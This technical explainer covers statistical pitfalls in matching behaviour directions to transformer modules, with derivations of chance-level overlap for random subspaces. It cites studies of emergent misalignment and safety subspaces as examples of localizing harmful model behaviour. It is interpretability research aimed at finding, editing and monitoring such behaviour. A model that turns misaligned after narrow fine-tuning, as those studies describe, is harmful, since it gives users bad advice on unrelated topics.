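# How module rank and dimensionality distort comparisons of directions across network components

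## What is being compared when a direction is matched to part of a network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a trained network does by examining its weights and internal activity. One of their tasks is localization, which means finding the part of the network that produces a given behaviour, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving harmful advice. A common approach is to find a direction in the network's internal space that represents the behaviour, then measure how closely each part's weights or outputs align with it. Researchers then treat the parts that align most closely as candidate sources of the behaviour.

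The scores often aren't comparable across parts of the network, even though they usually run from 0 to 1. A part that can write in many directions will line up fairly well with almost any direction. Understanding why requires some knowledge of the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models.

### The residual stream and the directions in it

A transformer handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of d numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer computes something from this list and adds the result back in, so at any depth the list equals the token's starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel. Layers have no other way to pass information to one another.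 In Meta's Llama 2 models, d ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

No individual number in the stream is special, because one could rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behavior. So there is little reason to expect number 1,703, for example, to mean "harmful". A particular combination of all d numbers might mean that, and such a combination is a direction.

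Researchers usually find a direction by taking a difference of means. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, applied this method to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in a narrow area starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. They ran the model on 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. At a given layer, they averaged the stream over the tokens of each answer, subtracted the aligned average from the misaligned one, averaged the 50 differences and scaled the result to length 1. The subtraction mostly cancels what the two answers share, such as the topic, but it keeps any systematic difference, including ones nobody was looking for. Haseeb and Tahir warn that their direction may also encode content or style.

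Other work uses the same subtraction with different groups. The persona vectors in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) come from prompts that ask for a trait and prompts that ask for its opposite. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) subtracted a model's average activation while playing other characters from its average activation as its default assistant self. The standard check is steering, which means adding a multiple of the direction to the stream and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. When Haseeb and Tahir did this at layer 23 of the model trained on extreme-sports advice, misaligned answers rose from 30 of 80 to 48 of 80.

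### What the modules add to the stream

A module is any part of the network with its own weights. Each transformer layer has an attention stage, made of several attention heads working in parallel, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron).

An attention head moves information between tokens. Its value matrix turns each token's stream vector into a shorter vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long. Its query and key matrices, also applied to the stream, determine how much weight each earlier token gets. The head averages the short vectors using those weights. Its output matrix then expands the average back to d numbers, which the model adds to the stream.

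An MLP works on one token at a time. Its up-projection turns the d numbers into a longer list with one entry per neuron, a nonlinear function is applied to that list, and the down-projection turns the result back into d numbers. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) treats each neuron as a separate small module, since it responds to one direction in the stream and adds a multiple of another.

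In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer holds many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Each chosen expert adds its output to the residual stream as an ordinary MLP does, but scaled by the weight the router gives it. DeepSeek's models use this design. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the smaller V4 model has 284 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token.

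*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to fine-tune a model, or train it further for a new task, with less computation and memory. A LoRA adapter leaves an existing matrix W₀ frozen and adds a trained product BA to it, where B has r columns and A has r rows. The paper found that an r of one or two can be enough, even in a model whose stream has 12,288 dimensions. B starts at zero, so the adapter changes nothing until training begins. With r = 1 on a down-projection, the adapter can only add multiples of one fixed vector to the output.

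Interpretability researchers say that a matrix "reads from" the residual stream when the model multiplies the stream by that matrix, and "writes to" the stream when the model adds the product of the matrix and its input to the stream.

### The geometry in three dimensions

Let a behaviour's direction be g = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), which has length 1 because 4/9 + 4/9 + 1/9 = 1. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For g and a stream vector h = (3, 0, 3), it is 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, which is how far h extends along g. Doubling h doubles the dot product. Cosine similarity removes this dependence on size by dividing the dot product by both vectors' lengths, which here gives 3/√18, or about 0.71. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

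A subspace is a line or plane through the origin, or the equivalent with more dimensions. Projecting g onto a subspace means finding the point in the subspace closest to g. For the plane of the first two axes, that point is (2/3, 2/3, 0). Its squared length, 8/9, is the projection energy, the share of g's squared length that lies in the plane. The projection energy for the line along the first axis is 4/9, which is also the squared cosine of the angle between g and that line.

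The same calculation also measures how precisely researchers have estimated a direction. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), difference-of-means directions from two halves of the data have a cosine of 0.82, against 0.01 for a random control. This is good agreement, but about a third of each direction's squared length is still orthogonal to the other (1 − 0.82² ≈ 0.33), and that error affects any score between a module and the direction.

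The matrix W with rows (0, 0, 3), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0) turns an input (x₁, x₂, x₃) into (3x₃, x₂, 0). The first input number has no effect, and the third output number is always zero. W has rank 2, meaning that its output depends on two independent input directions and varies along two independent output directions.

The singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pieces of rank one:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

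Each piece takes the dot product of the input with a unit vector v, multiplies it by a number σ (the singular value), and outputs the result along a unit vector u. The v's are at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. For our W, the larger piece has σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (0, 0, 1) and u₁ = (1, 0, 0). The smaller piece has σ₂ = 1 and v₂ = u₂ = (0, 1, 0). The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

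The v's span the read side of the matrix W and the u's span its write side, and the same direction can have a different projection energy on each. Our g has a projection energy of 8/9 on the write side and 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9 on the read side. The write side is relevant to whether W can push the stream along g, and the read side to whether W responds to g when g is already in the stream.

Some papers write vectors as rows and multiply them by matrices on the right, which swaps the roles of the left and right singular vectors, u and v. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), for example, the write subspace of an attention layer comes from its right singular vectors.

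A matrix can also be split in other ways. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) also uses rank-one pieces, but it allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns and chooses them by their effect on the model's output.

### Which comparisons are legitimate

A cosine means something only if both vectors belong to the same space. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, lists the dimensions of the Llama 2 models and sorts their matrices by whether they read from the stream or write to it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, with 40 heads per layer, this gives:

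| Matrix | Input | Output | Side to compare with a stream direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value (one head) | stream, 5,120 | head's own space, 128 | input |
| Attention output (one head) | head's own space, 128 | stream, 5,120 | output |
| MLP up-projections (Llama has two) | stream, 5,120 | neurons, 13,824 | input |
| MLP down-projection | neurons, 13,824 | stream, 5,120 | output |

Which of an adapter's vectors lie in the residual stream depends on the matrix it modifies. Only the columns of B do on a down-projection, and only the rows of A do on a query matrix.

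Software will reject a dot product between a vector of 13,824 numbers and one of 5,120, but it can't detect a mistaken comparison between vectors of the same length. The short vectors from a layer's 40 heads, placed side by side, contain 40 × 128 = 5,120 numbers, which is also the width of the stream. In an adapter on the full attention output matrix, the rows of A and the columns of B therefore have the same length, and the cosine between g and a row of A can be computed without an error even though it is meaningless.

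Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind a diagram meant to show how strongly one attention head reads what another has written. The code had moved a matrix from one end of a product to the other. The matrix shapes still fitted, but this step preserves only the eigenvalues, not the norm they wanted to measure. The corrected diagram showed more interaction between heads than the original.

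Even in the right space, a comparison can go wrong in three ways. First, a transformer rescales the stream before each module reads it, partly with learned factors for each coordinate. Cancedda multiplies those factors into the matrix that follows, and a read-side comparison that skips this step uses the wrong vectors. Second, the direction for a behaviour can change from layer to layer (Haseeb and Tahir compute a separate one for each of their model's 36 layers). Third, projection energy is a square and has no sign, so a head that removes g from the stream gets the same score as one that adds it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do remove what other layers have written.

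A few recent models have more than one residual stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which keeps four parallel streams of 4,096 numbers each and learns how to combine them. After the first layer, the average cosine between streams is only about 0.4. Each module still takes in and returns one vector of 4,096 numbers, so the table's reasoning applies here too, but a direction measured in one stream may not mean the same thing in another.

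We can also compare two modules with each other, without reference to any behaviour. The composition score of Elhage and colleagues multiplies a reading matrix R by a writing matrix W and divides the size of the product by the sizes of the factors, ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖‖W‖), where the size of a matrix is the root of the sum of its squared entries. When both matrices have rank one, the score is the absolute value of the cosine between the direction R reads and the direction W writes. *Talking Heads* (2024) uses the score to find pairs of heads whose connection runs through only one or two dimensions of the stream. Other work compares subspaces directly. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* studies small models with a 128-dimensional stream and reports a mean cosine of 0.92 between the subspace that attention writes to and the one that the MLP reads from, and 0.33 between the MLP's own read and write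 subspaces. Whether 0.33 is low depends on the mean cosine between unrelated subspaces of that size.

### A random line and a random plane

Suppose again that there are three dimensions, and that a rank-1 module unrelated to g writes along a line chosen at random, with every orientation equally likely. Its squared cosine with g averages 1/3. To see why, take a unit vector along the line and choose axes so that g lies along one of them. The vector's squared coordinate on that axis is the squared cosine. Its three squared coordinates sum to 1 and no axis is favoured, so each averages 1/3.

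If the module has rank 2, it writes into a random plane. The plane misses only the part of g that lies along the line perpendicular to it. That line is also random, so it accounts for 1/3 of g's squared length on average, and the plane captures the other 2/3.

Neither module has any connection with the behaviour, yet one scores twice as high as the other. In the earlier example, the plane scored 8/9 with g and the line along the first axis scored 4/9. Dividing each score by the average for a random plane or a random line gives 4/3 in both cases, so the plane matches g no better than the line does, relative to chance.

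In a real stream the numbers shrink, but the ratio between modules doesn't. By the same symmetry a random subspace of rank r captures r/d of a direction on average, which in Llama 2 13B is 1/5,120 for a rank-one adapter and 1/40 for an attention head. A down-projection whose 13,824 columns span the whole stream captures all of it, and scores a perfect 1 with every direction there is. (All this assumes that no orientation is favoured, and real activations do favour some.)

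Elhage and colleagues corrected their scores between attention heads by subtracting the score that random matrices of the same shapes produce, and Wang proves that the squared composition score averages exactly 1/d by chance. Both scores compare two modules and are weighted by singular values. Someone who projects a behaviour's direction onto a mix of adapters, heads and MLPs, then sorts them by the raw result, will tend to attribute the behaviour to the widest module. Any attempt to edit, remove or monitor the behaviour would then target the wrong module.

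Haseeb and Tahir avoided much of this by comparing only attention heads, 368 of them from one architecture, so no candidate had an advantage of size. They copied each head's output from the misaligned model into the original one, measured how far the stream moved towards the direction, and kept the five heads that moved it furthest for each of three models. They then replaced those five heads' outputs in each misaligned model with the original model's outputs. In the model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9%. Replacing ten sets of randomly chosen heads from the same layers reduced it to 33.5% on average, so about a third of the drop did not depend on which heads they picked. In the finance model, the selected heads cut the rate from 50.7% to 12.5%, while random ones left it slightly higher, at 55.3%.

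*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) uses a similar control for experts. Forcing a model to use one particular expert makes it produce more religious words, but random experts that match it in output size or in how often they are active don't have this effect.

Controls like these are easy to find when the model has hundreds of other modules of the same shape. A comparison between a rank-one adapter, a head and an expert has no such set of matching modules, so the chance level for each has to be estimated another way.

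## How much overlap do unrelated directions and subspaces show by chance?

One way to find the overlap expected by chance is to calculate it from a null model, an exact assumption about what "unrelated" means. The simplest null model treats every orientation in d dimensions as equally likely. Under this model, a random direction is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers divided by its Euclidean length, and a random k-dimensional subspace is the span of k such vectors. *Multivariate analysis and Jacobi ensembles* (Johnstone, 2008) and *Principal angles between random subspaces and polynomials in two free projections* (Aubrun, 2021) both use this construction. Real activations don't fit the assumption exactly, so the results are a first approximation.

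### Two directions

If we rotate the space so that a fixed unit vector u lies along the first axis, the cosine between u and a random unit vector v is v's first coordinate. That coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive, so it averages 0. The squares of v's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in a stream of 4,096 numbers.

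*Probability Tools for Sequential Random Projection* (2024) gives the full distribution of the cosine between unrelated directions, which for large d is almost exactly a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√d. With d = 4,096, 95% of unrelated pairs have a cosine between −0.031 and 0.031, and about one pair in 700 has a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. A cosine of 0.05 is unremarkable in a smaller space. For example, *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) uses vectors of 384 numbers, for which the typical cosine between unrelated pairs is 0.051.

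The same study uses 120° as a second reference value. Independent directions are about 90° apart, but three vectors of similar length that add up to roughly zero are about 120° apart. Subtracting a common mean from three unrelated vectors produces this arrangement. If someone centred three persona vectors this way and found cosines of −0.5 between them, the traits would look strongly opposed, but the subtraction alone could explain the result.

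### A direction and a module

If a module writes to a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, we can rotate the coordinates so that the subspace spans the first k axes. The projection energy of a random direction is then the sum of its first k squared coordinates, which averages k/d.

To judge a particular score we also need to know how far unrelated modules stray from this average. *An exponential improvement for Ramsey lower bounds* (2025), a paper on graph theory, has a short derivation in an appendix. Write the random direction as x/|x|, where the entries of x are independent standard normal numbers. Let z be the sum of the first k squared entries and w the sum of the others. The projection energy is then z/(z + w). The two sums are independent and follow chi-squared distributions with k and d − k degrees of freedom, and a ratio built in this way follows a Beta distribution:

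projection energy ~ Beta(k/2, (d − k)/2)

mean = k/d

variance = 2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2))

The variance matches the one in *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics*, where the same quantity arises for a different reason. The distribution is the same whether the direction or the subspace is random. *The hedgehog uniquely minimises every p-energy* (2026) obtains it with a fixed direction and a random subspace.

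For d = 4,096 the formulas give:

| Rank k | Example of a module | Mean energy, k/d | Standard deviation | Energy that 1 in 20 exceed | Typical length, √(k/d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rank-1 adapter | 0.00024 | 0.00035 | 0.00094 | 0.016 |
| 32 | rank-32 adapter | 0.0078 | 0.0019 | 0.011 | 0.088 |
| 128 | attention head | 0.031 | 0.0038 | 0.038 | 0.18 |
| 1,536 | expert with 1,536 neurons | 0.375 | 0.011 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
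| 4,096 | full-rank MLP | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |

The last column matters because some papers report the length of the projection instead of its square. When an expert is unrelated to a behaviour, the projection of the behaviour's direction onto the expert's subspace typically has a length of 0.61. This corresponds to an angle of 52° and would look like a strong finding in most settings. A rank-1 adapter with a cosine of 0.3 scores half as much, but 0.3 is 19 standard deviations from zero for a random line, so the adapter is the one that deserves attention.

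Dividing each score by k/d gives unrelated modules the same average, but the scores of narrow modules still vary far more around it. When k is much smaller than d, the standard deviation is about √(2/k) times the mean. One in 20 unrelated rank-1 adapters scores nearly four times its chance level or higher, while an attention head at four times its chance level would be 24 standard deviations above the mean.

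*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) divides the share of a matrix's energy that falls in a subspace by k/d, then takes the base-2 logarithm, so that 0 means chance and 1 means twice chance. According to its appendix, random subspaces average below 0 on this scale, because low ratios lower the average of a logarithm more than high ratios raise it. When the energy lies along one direction, the average is about −1.8 for a random line but about −0.01 for a random 128-dimensional subspace. Unrelated adapters would therefore score lower than unrelated heads on average, even after the correction for rank.

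At the bottom of the table, the score is uninformative because a full-rank module scores 1 even with a vector of random noise. Most ordinary MLPs are full-rank because they have more neurons than the stream has dimensions. Single experts often aren't, but three experts with 1,536 neurons each have 4,608 output vectors in total, enough to span all 4,096 dimensions. Even with one such expert, a real effect can't stand out much from chance, because the score can be at most 2.7 times its chance level.

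The usual remedy is to keep only the k strongest singular directions of a matrix, so the researcher's choice of k sets the chance level. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics or on harmful answers, and measured how much of each weight change lay within the top k directions of the earlier change that had made the model safe. The share rose linearly with k, and random subspaces gave the same line. This matches k/d, the share expected in a d-dimensional space when the subspace has no special relation to the weight change.

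### Two subspaces

Comparing two modules, or a module with a behaviour that occupies several directions, means comparing subspaces. The standard tool is the list of principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, except that each new vector must be orthogonal to those already chosen from its subspace. There are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. In practice, one singular value decomposition gives them all. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles.

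The sum of the squared singular values of a matrix equals the sum of its squared entries. Row i of Q₁ᵀQ₂ contains the coordinates of the i-th basis vector of the first subspace after projection onto the second, so its squared entries add up to that vector's projection energy. There are k₁ rows, and each contributes k₂/d on average:

expected sum of squared cosines = k₁k₂/d

We can check the formula with two random planes in three dimensions, for which it gives an expected overlap of 2 × 2/3 = 4/3. The planes meet in a line, which contributes a squared cosine of 1. The other angle equals the angle between the lines perpendicular to the planes. The squared cosine of the angle between two random lines averages 1/3, so the expected total is 1 + 1/3 = 4/3.

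Most papers divide the sum by the smaller of the two dimensions. As *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains, a score of 1 then means that the larger subspace contains all of the smaller one. The chance level becomes max(k₁, k₂)/d, a formula that Ponkshe and colleagues also give, so for a given d it depends only on the larger subspace's dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, an expert with 1,536 neurons has an expected overlap of 0.375 with either an unrelated rank-1 adapter or an unrelated attention head.

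The overlap between random subspaces varies very little around these values when both subspaces have many dimensions. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, computed the overlap for 50 random pairs at each of many sizes. The average followed k/d, and they describe the band that held 90% of the pairs as almost imperceptible.

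In GPT-2 small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions and each attention head has 64. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) scores pairs of heads by the unnormalized sum of squared cosines. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space have no direction in common, yet their expected score is 64 × 64/768, or about 5.3. The score for real heads therefore can't be read as a count of shared directions. It is such a count when both subspaces are built from a shared set of axes, which is the case the paper uses to motivate it. The standard deviation for random subspaces is only about 0.11, so a score of 6 would be far outside chance while exceeding the chance level by just 13%. The paper handles this by comparing the scores with a reference distribution from random subspaces.

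The chance level depends on the measure. For heads of dimension 128 in a 768-dimensional stream, k/d is 0.167. Bushnaq and colleagues instead compare whole head matrices, using a similarity that gives more weight to directions with larger singular values. They derive a chance level of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, for this measure, and a simulation gives the same number.

Another common variant averages the cosines without squaring them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) does this for 16-dimensional subspaces in a Llama model and compares the results with 1,000 pairs of random subspaces. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) does the same for subspaces that represent the same answers in two languages, and adds a second comparison with independently trained models. For two unrelated subspaces of the same modest dimension k, the mean cosine is about 0.85√(k/d). With k = 16 and d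 = 4,096, that is 0.053, while the mean squared cosine is 0.0039, so confusing the two measures produces a more than tenfold error.

*Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* reports a mean cosine of 0.33 between an MLP's read and write subspaces. By the same formula, unrelated subspaces of about 19 dimensions in a 128-dimensional stream have that mean cosine by chance. For larger subspaces, 0.33 would be below chance.

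### The best-matched pair

It is tempting to look only at the first principal angle, since one closely shared direction might be all that two modules need to communicate. But that angle is the result of a search through every direction in both subspaces, and its cosine lies far above the average even when the subspaces are unrelated. (Picking the best-scoring module out of hundreds inflates a score in a similar way.)

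Statisticians ran into this problem long before anyone studied transformers. Principal cosines are the same thing as canonical correlations, which measure how strongly two groups of variables are related, and researchers wanted to know how large the top correlation gets when the groups are independent. Wachter found the limiting distribution in 1980. Write a = k₁/d and b = k₂/d. When both subspaces and the space around them are large, nearly all the squared cosines that aren't exactly 0 or 1 lie between two edges:

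upper edge = (√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a)))²

lower edge = (√(a(1 − b)) − √(b(1 − a)))²

If both subspaces have dimension k, the upper edge is 4a(1 − a) and the lower edge is 0. If a and b are small, the largest cosine is close to √a + √b, which follows from an approximation Johnstone gives. For equal dimensions, this is twice the typical cosine, and the largest squared cosine is about four times the average.

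| Unrelated pair, d = 4,096 | Mean squared cosine | Largest cosine | Smallest angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| two rank-32 adapters | 0.0078 | 0.18 | 80° |
| two attention heads (128) | 0.031 | 0.35 | 70° |
| a head and an expert (1,536) | 0.375 | 0.74 | 42° |
| two experts (1,536) | 0.375 | 0.97 | 14° |

The closest directions in two unrelated experts, taking one from each, will therefore be 14° apart, a cosine of about 0.97. In GPT-2 small, which has a narrower residual stream, the closest directions in two unrelated heads have a cosine of about 0.55.

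Still larger subspaces must share some directions exactly. Aubrun notes that two random subspaces share k₁ + k₂ − d dimensions whenever that number is positive, so two modules of rank 2,304 in a 4,096-dimensional stream have 512 dimensions in common. Aubrun also proves that when each subspace has half the dimensions of the space, the principal angles spread evenly between 0° and 90°. Two unrelated modules of rank 2,048 in the same stream would therefore have about 23 principal angles below 1°.

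The largest cosine falls near the edge, and Johnstone worked out how much it fluctuates. For two unrelated 128-dimensional heads, his formulas put the largest squared cosine at about 0.117, with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The approximation is good even for small subspaces. In 10,000 simulated draws equivalent to subspaces of 5 and 10 dimensions in a 50-dimensional space, a threshold meant to exceed 95% of the results exceeded 95.5% of them. Researchers can therefore test the best-matched pair against chance, as long as they compare it with Johnstone's distribution rather than with k/d.

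Measures that use only the worst-matched pair have the opposite weakness. The lower edge for subspaces of equal dimension is 0, so two random ones almost always include a pair of directions close to 90° apart. Fernandez and colleagues found that a distance based on the largest angle hardly changed with the size of the subspaces or of the space around them. They chose the average squared cosine to compare a network's largest parameters with the directions in which its loss curves most sharply. In a network of more than 11 million parameters, that overlap was up to 1,000 times its chance level.

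Plotting all the principal angles between two subspaces beside those between random subspaces avoids choosing a single summary of their overlap. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) does this for the outputs of the language model OLMo-1b on ordinary text and on nonsense. The subspaces for the two sets of outputs overlap significantly more than random subspaces of the same dimension.

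### Matched-rank baselines and angles in degrees

Researchers can also estimate chance overlap without a formula by measuring the overlap between random subspaces of the same rank as the real ones. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, did this while investigating why models choose wrong answers when their activations contain the right one. At each layer of two models, they trained one linear classifier to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would pick. A classifier for four options has four weight vectors, but adding the same vector to all four doesn't change its decision. Park and colleagues therefore subtracted the mean of the four vectors from each, which leaves at most three dimensions, and measured the average principal angle between the two classifiers' subspaces.

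Park and colleagues computed a baseline by putting random vectors through the same steps, including the subtraction. Over 100 draws, the mean angle was about 88.7° in a residual stream of roughly 4,000 dimensions. This matches the theoretical value, since unrelated three-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have a mean cosine of about 0.022, which corresponds to 88.7°. The real subspaces were 60° to 80° apart in the early and middle layers and close to 90° apart in the late layers. Park and colleagues conclude that the signal for the correct answer and the signal for the model's choice become nearly as misaligned as two random subspaces in the layers where the model's answer becomes fixed.

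Degrees make this conclusion difficult to assess. Near 90°, the cosine is almost exactly the remaining gap to 90°, measured in radians, so the squared cosine grows with the square of the gap. Suppose that all three principal angles have the same size. The chance level for the mean squared cosine is 3/4,096, or 0.00073, and the comparison looks like this:

| Angle | Squared cosine | Multiple of chance |
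|---|---|---|
| 89° | 0.0003 | 0.4 |
| 87° | 0.0027 | 3.7 |
| 85° | 0.0076 | 10 |
| 80° | 0.030 | 41 |
| 70° | 0.12 | 160 |
| 60° | 0.25 | 340 |

The overlaps in the first two rows differ by a factor of nine, but their angles are almost impossible to tell apart on a plot that runs from 0° to 90°. An angle "close to 90°" could mean an overlap several times chance or less than half of it. An angle of 80° looks nearly orthogonal, but its overlap is 41 times chance.

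Averaging the angles also hides whether the overlap is spread across dimensions or concentrated in one. Angles of 70°, 70° and 70° have the same mean as 30°, 90° and 90°, but the first set describes a faint resemblance in every dimension and the second a single strongly shared direction. The second set also has more than twice the total squared cosine.

Park and colleagues also compared the subspace for the model's choice with the directions that determine the probabilities of the answer symbols, such as A or B. At the layers where they intervened, the mean angle was 65° to 70°, and they describe the two subspaces as clearly separated. That description is fair because most of each subspace lies outside the other at such angles, but the overlap is still around 200 times what chance would produce. Since a low overlap can be strong evidence of a connection, researchers should state whether they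 are arguing that two subspaces are related or that they are the same.

The problem grows with the dimension of the space. *What Does Model Growth Really Add?* (2026) compares two sets of 36 directions, each describing how newly added blocks can change a model's output, in a space of about 12.9 million dimensions. It sorts the principal angles into bins, the last of which covers 85° to 90°. All 36 angles between random subspaces fall in that bin, while about 15 of the 36 real angles are below 85°. The paper describes this as a small shared core, with the other directions turned to near-orthogonality. But Wachter's formula puts the smallest angle between random subspaces of this size at about 89.8°, so the last bin is roughly 25 times wider than the range expected by chance. A principal angle of 86° would count as near-orthogonal, even though its squared cosine is more than 1,700 times the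 chance average.

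## Does weighting by singular values remove the effect of rank?

The overlap measures in the previous section depend only on a matrix's span, the set of directions it can write to. A direction in the span counts in full even if the module barely writes along it. Weighting each direction by its squared singular value instead gives a module a high score only for directions along which it writes strongly. Weighting also gives every module the same chance level, but rank still determines how much the scores of unrelated modules vary around that level and how high a score can be.

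### The average and the spread

For a matrix M that writes to the stream and a unit direction g, the weighted score is

s = ‖Mᵀg‖² / ‖M‖²

If M has singular values σᵢ and output directions uᵢ, this equals

s = w₁(u₁·g)² + w₂(u₂·g)² + …, where wᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Each w is one direction's share of the matrix's energy. The shares add up to 1, so s is a weighted average of squared cosines. Yamagiwa and colleagues note that ‖M‖² is the mean squared length of the output when the inputs are spread evenly over all directions. For such inputs, s is the share of the output's energy that falls along g.

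The read side works the same way, with Mg in place of Mᵀg. The small matrix W from the first section has singular values 3 and 1, so its shares are 9/10 and 1/10. Its read span captured 5/9 of g = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), a little under the chance level of 2/3. The weighted score is 9/10 × 1/9 + 1/10 × 4/9, or 0.14, which is less than half its chance level of 1/3. W responds mostly to the third input number, where g is small, and the span-only score does not account for this.

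Each squared cosine averages 1/d when g is a random direction, so any weighted average of them also averages 1/d, at any rank. If all k singular values are equal, every share is 1/k, so s is the projection energy divided by the rank, k.

To find the variance, rotate the space so that the u's lie along the coordinate axes. The squared cosines become the squared coordinates xᵢ² of a random unit vector. For such a vector, xᵢ⁴ averages 3/(d(d + 2)) and xᵢ²xⱼ² averages 1/(d(d + 2)). Subtracting 1/d² from each gives

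variance of xᵢ² = 2(d − 1) / (d²(d + 2))

covariance of xᵢ² and xⱼ² = −2 / (d²(d + 2))

The covariance is negative because the squares must add up to 1, so one can grow only at the expense of the others. Multiplying the variances by wᵢ² and the covariances by wᵢwⱼ, then adding everything up, gives

variance of s = 2/(d(d + 2)) × (Σwᵢ² − 1/d)

The singular values enter only through Σwᵢ². The inverse of this sum is the participation ratio, which serves here as the effective rank. The ratio equals k when k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, and it falls towards 1 as one value dominates. For W it is 1.22, although the rank is 2. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which presents a method for finding circuits of attention heads, uses the same ratio to measure how many singular directions are active.

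When the effective rank is far below d, the standard deviation is about √(2/effective rank) times the mean. The table gives scores as multiples of the chance level 1/d, for d = 4,096. The singular values within each module are equal, except for the head in the second row.

| Module | Effective rank | Standard deviation | Score that 1 in 20 exceed | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rank-1 adapter | 1 | 1.41 | 3.8 | 4,096 |
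| head with half its energy in one direction | 4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 2,048 |
| rank-32 adapter | 32 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 128 |
| attention head (128) | 128 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 32 |
| expert (1,536) | 1,536 | 0.03 | 1.05 | 2.7 |

Suppose someone ranks 100 rank-1 adapters and 100 heads with equal singular values, none of which has anything to do with the behaviour. About 25 adapters and one head will score above 1.3 times chance, while about 60 adapters and probably no heads will score below 0.7 times chance. Because the adapters fill both ends of the ranking, anyone who reads it from the top will conclude that they are responsible for the behaviour. With the raw span-only score, the same reader would have concluded that the widest module was responsible.

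Both heads in the table have rank 128, but the weighted score of the one with uneven singular values fluctuates almost six times as much. Comparing only modules of the same shape therefore doesn't make their weighted scores equally reliable.

The highest possible score also differs between modules (last column). It equals the largest share, w₁, and a module reaches it when g is its strongest direction. A head with equal singular values can't score above 1/128, even if g lies entirely inside its span. A rank-1 adapter gets the same score with a cosine of 0.088, when its line captures less than 1% of g's squared norm. Both results are well above chance, but the equal scores describe very different relationships to g.

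Weighting has one clear advantage for wide modules, because a full-rank MLP's span-only score is 1 for every direction, while its weighted score varies between directions if its singular values are unequal.

### Composition scores between heads

The composition score of Elhage and colleagues applies the same weighting to a pair of modules. For an earlier head with matrix A and a later head with matrix B, the score is ‖BA‖ / (‖B‖‖A‖). A is the earlier head's OV matrix, the product of its output and value matrices. B is either the later head's OV matrix or its QK matrix, which combines its query and key matrices. This gives separate scores for how much the earlier head feeds the later head's queries, keys and values.

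Yamagiwa and colleagues expand the squared score in terms of singular vectors. For each pairing of a direction A writes with a direction B reads, they multiply the squared cosine between the two directions by the product of their energy shares, then sum the results. The products of energy shares add up to 1, so the squared score is again a weighted average of squared cosines, and its mean for unrelated heads is again 1/d. The score is therefore about 1/√d by chance, or 0.036 in GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions.

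Subtracting the score of random matrices, as Elhage and colleagues do, moves the zero point and makes a diagram easier to read, but it can't change which pairs come out on top. All the heads in their model have the same shape, so they subtracted the same number from every pair. Even a mixture of adapters and heads would keep nearly the same order, because 1/√d doesn't depend on rank. (The mean is slightly lower when both matrices have rank one, at about 0.8/√d.)

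The spread does differ from pair to pair. If A and B have effective ranks a and b, averaging over all rotations gives

variance of the squared score = 2/((d − 1)(d + 2)) × (1/a − 1/d)(1/b − 1/d)

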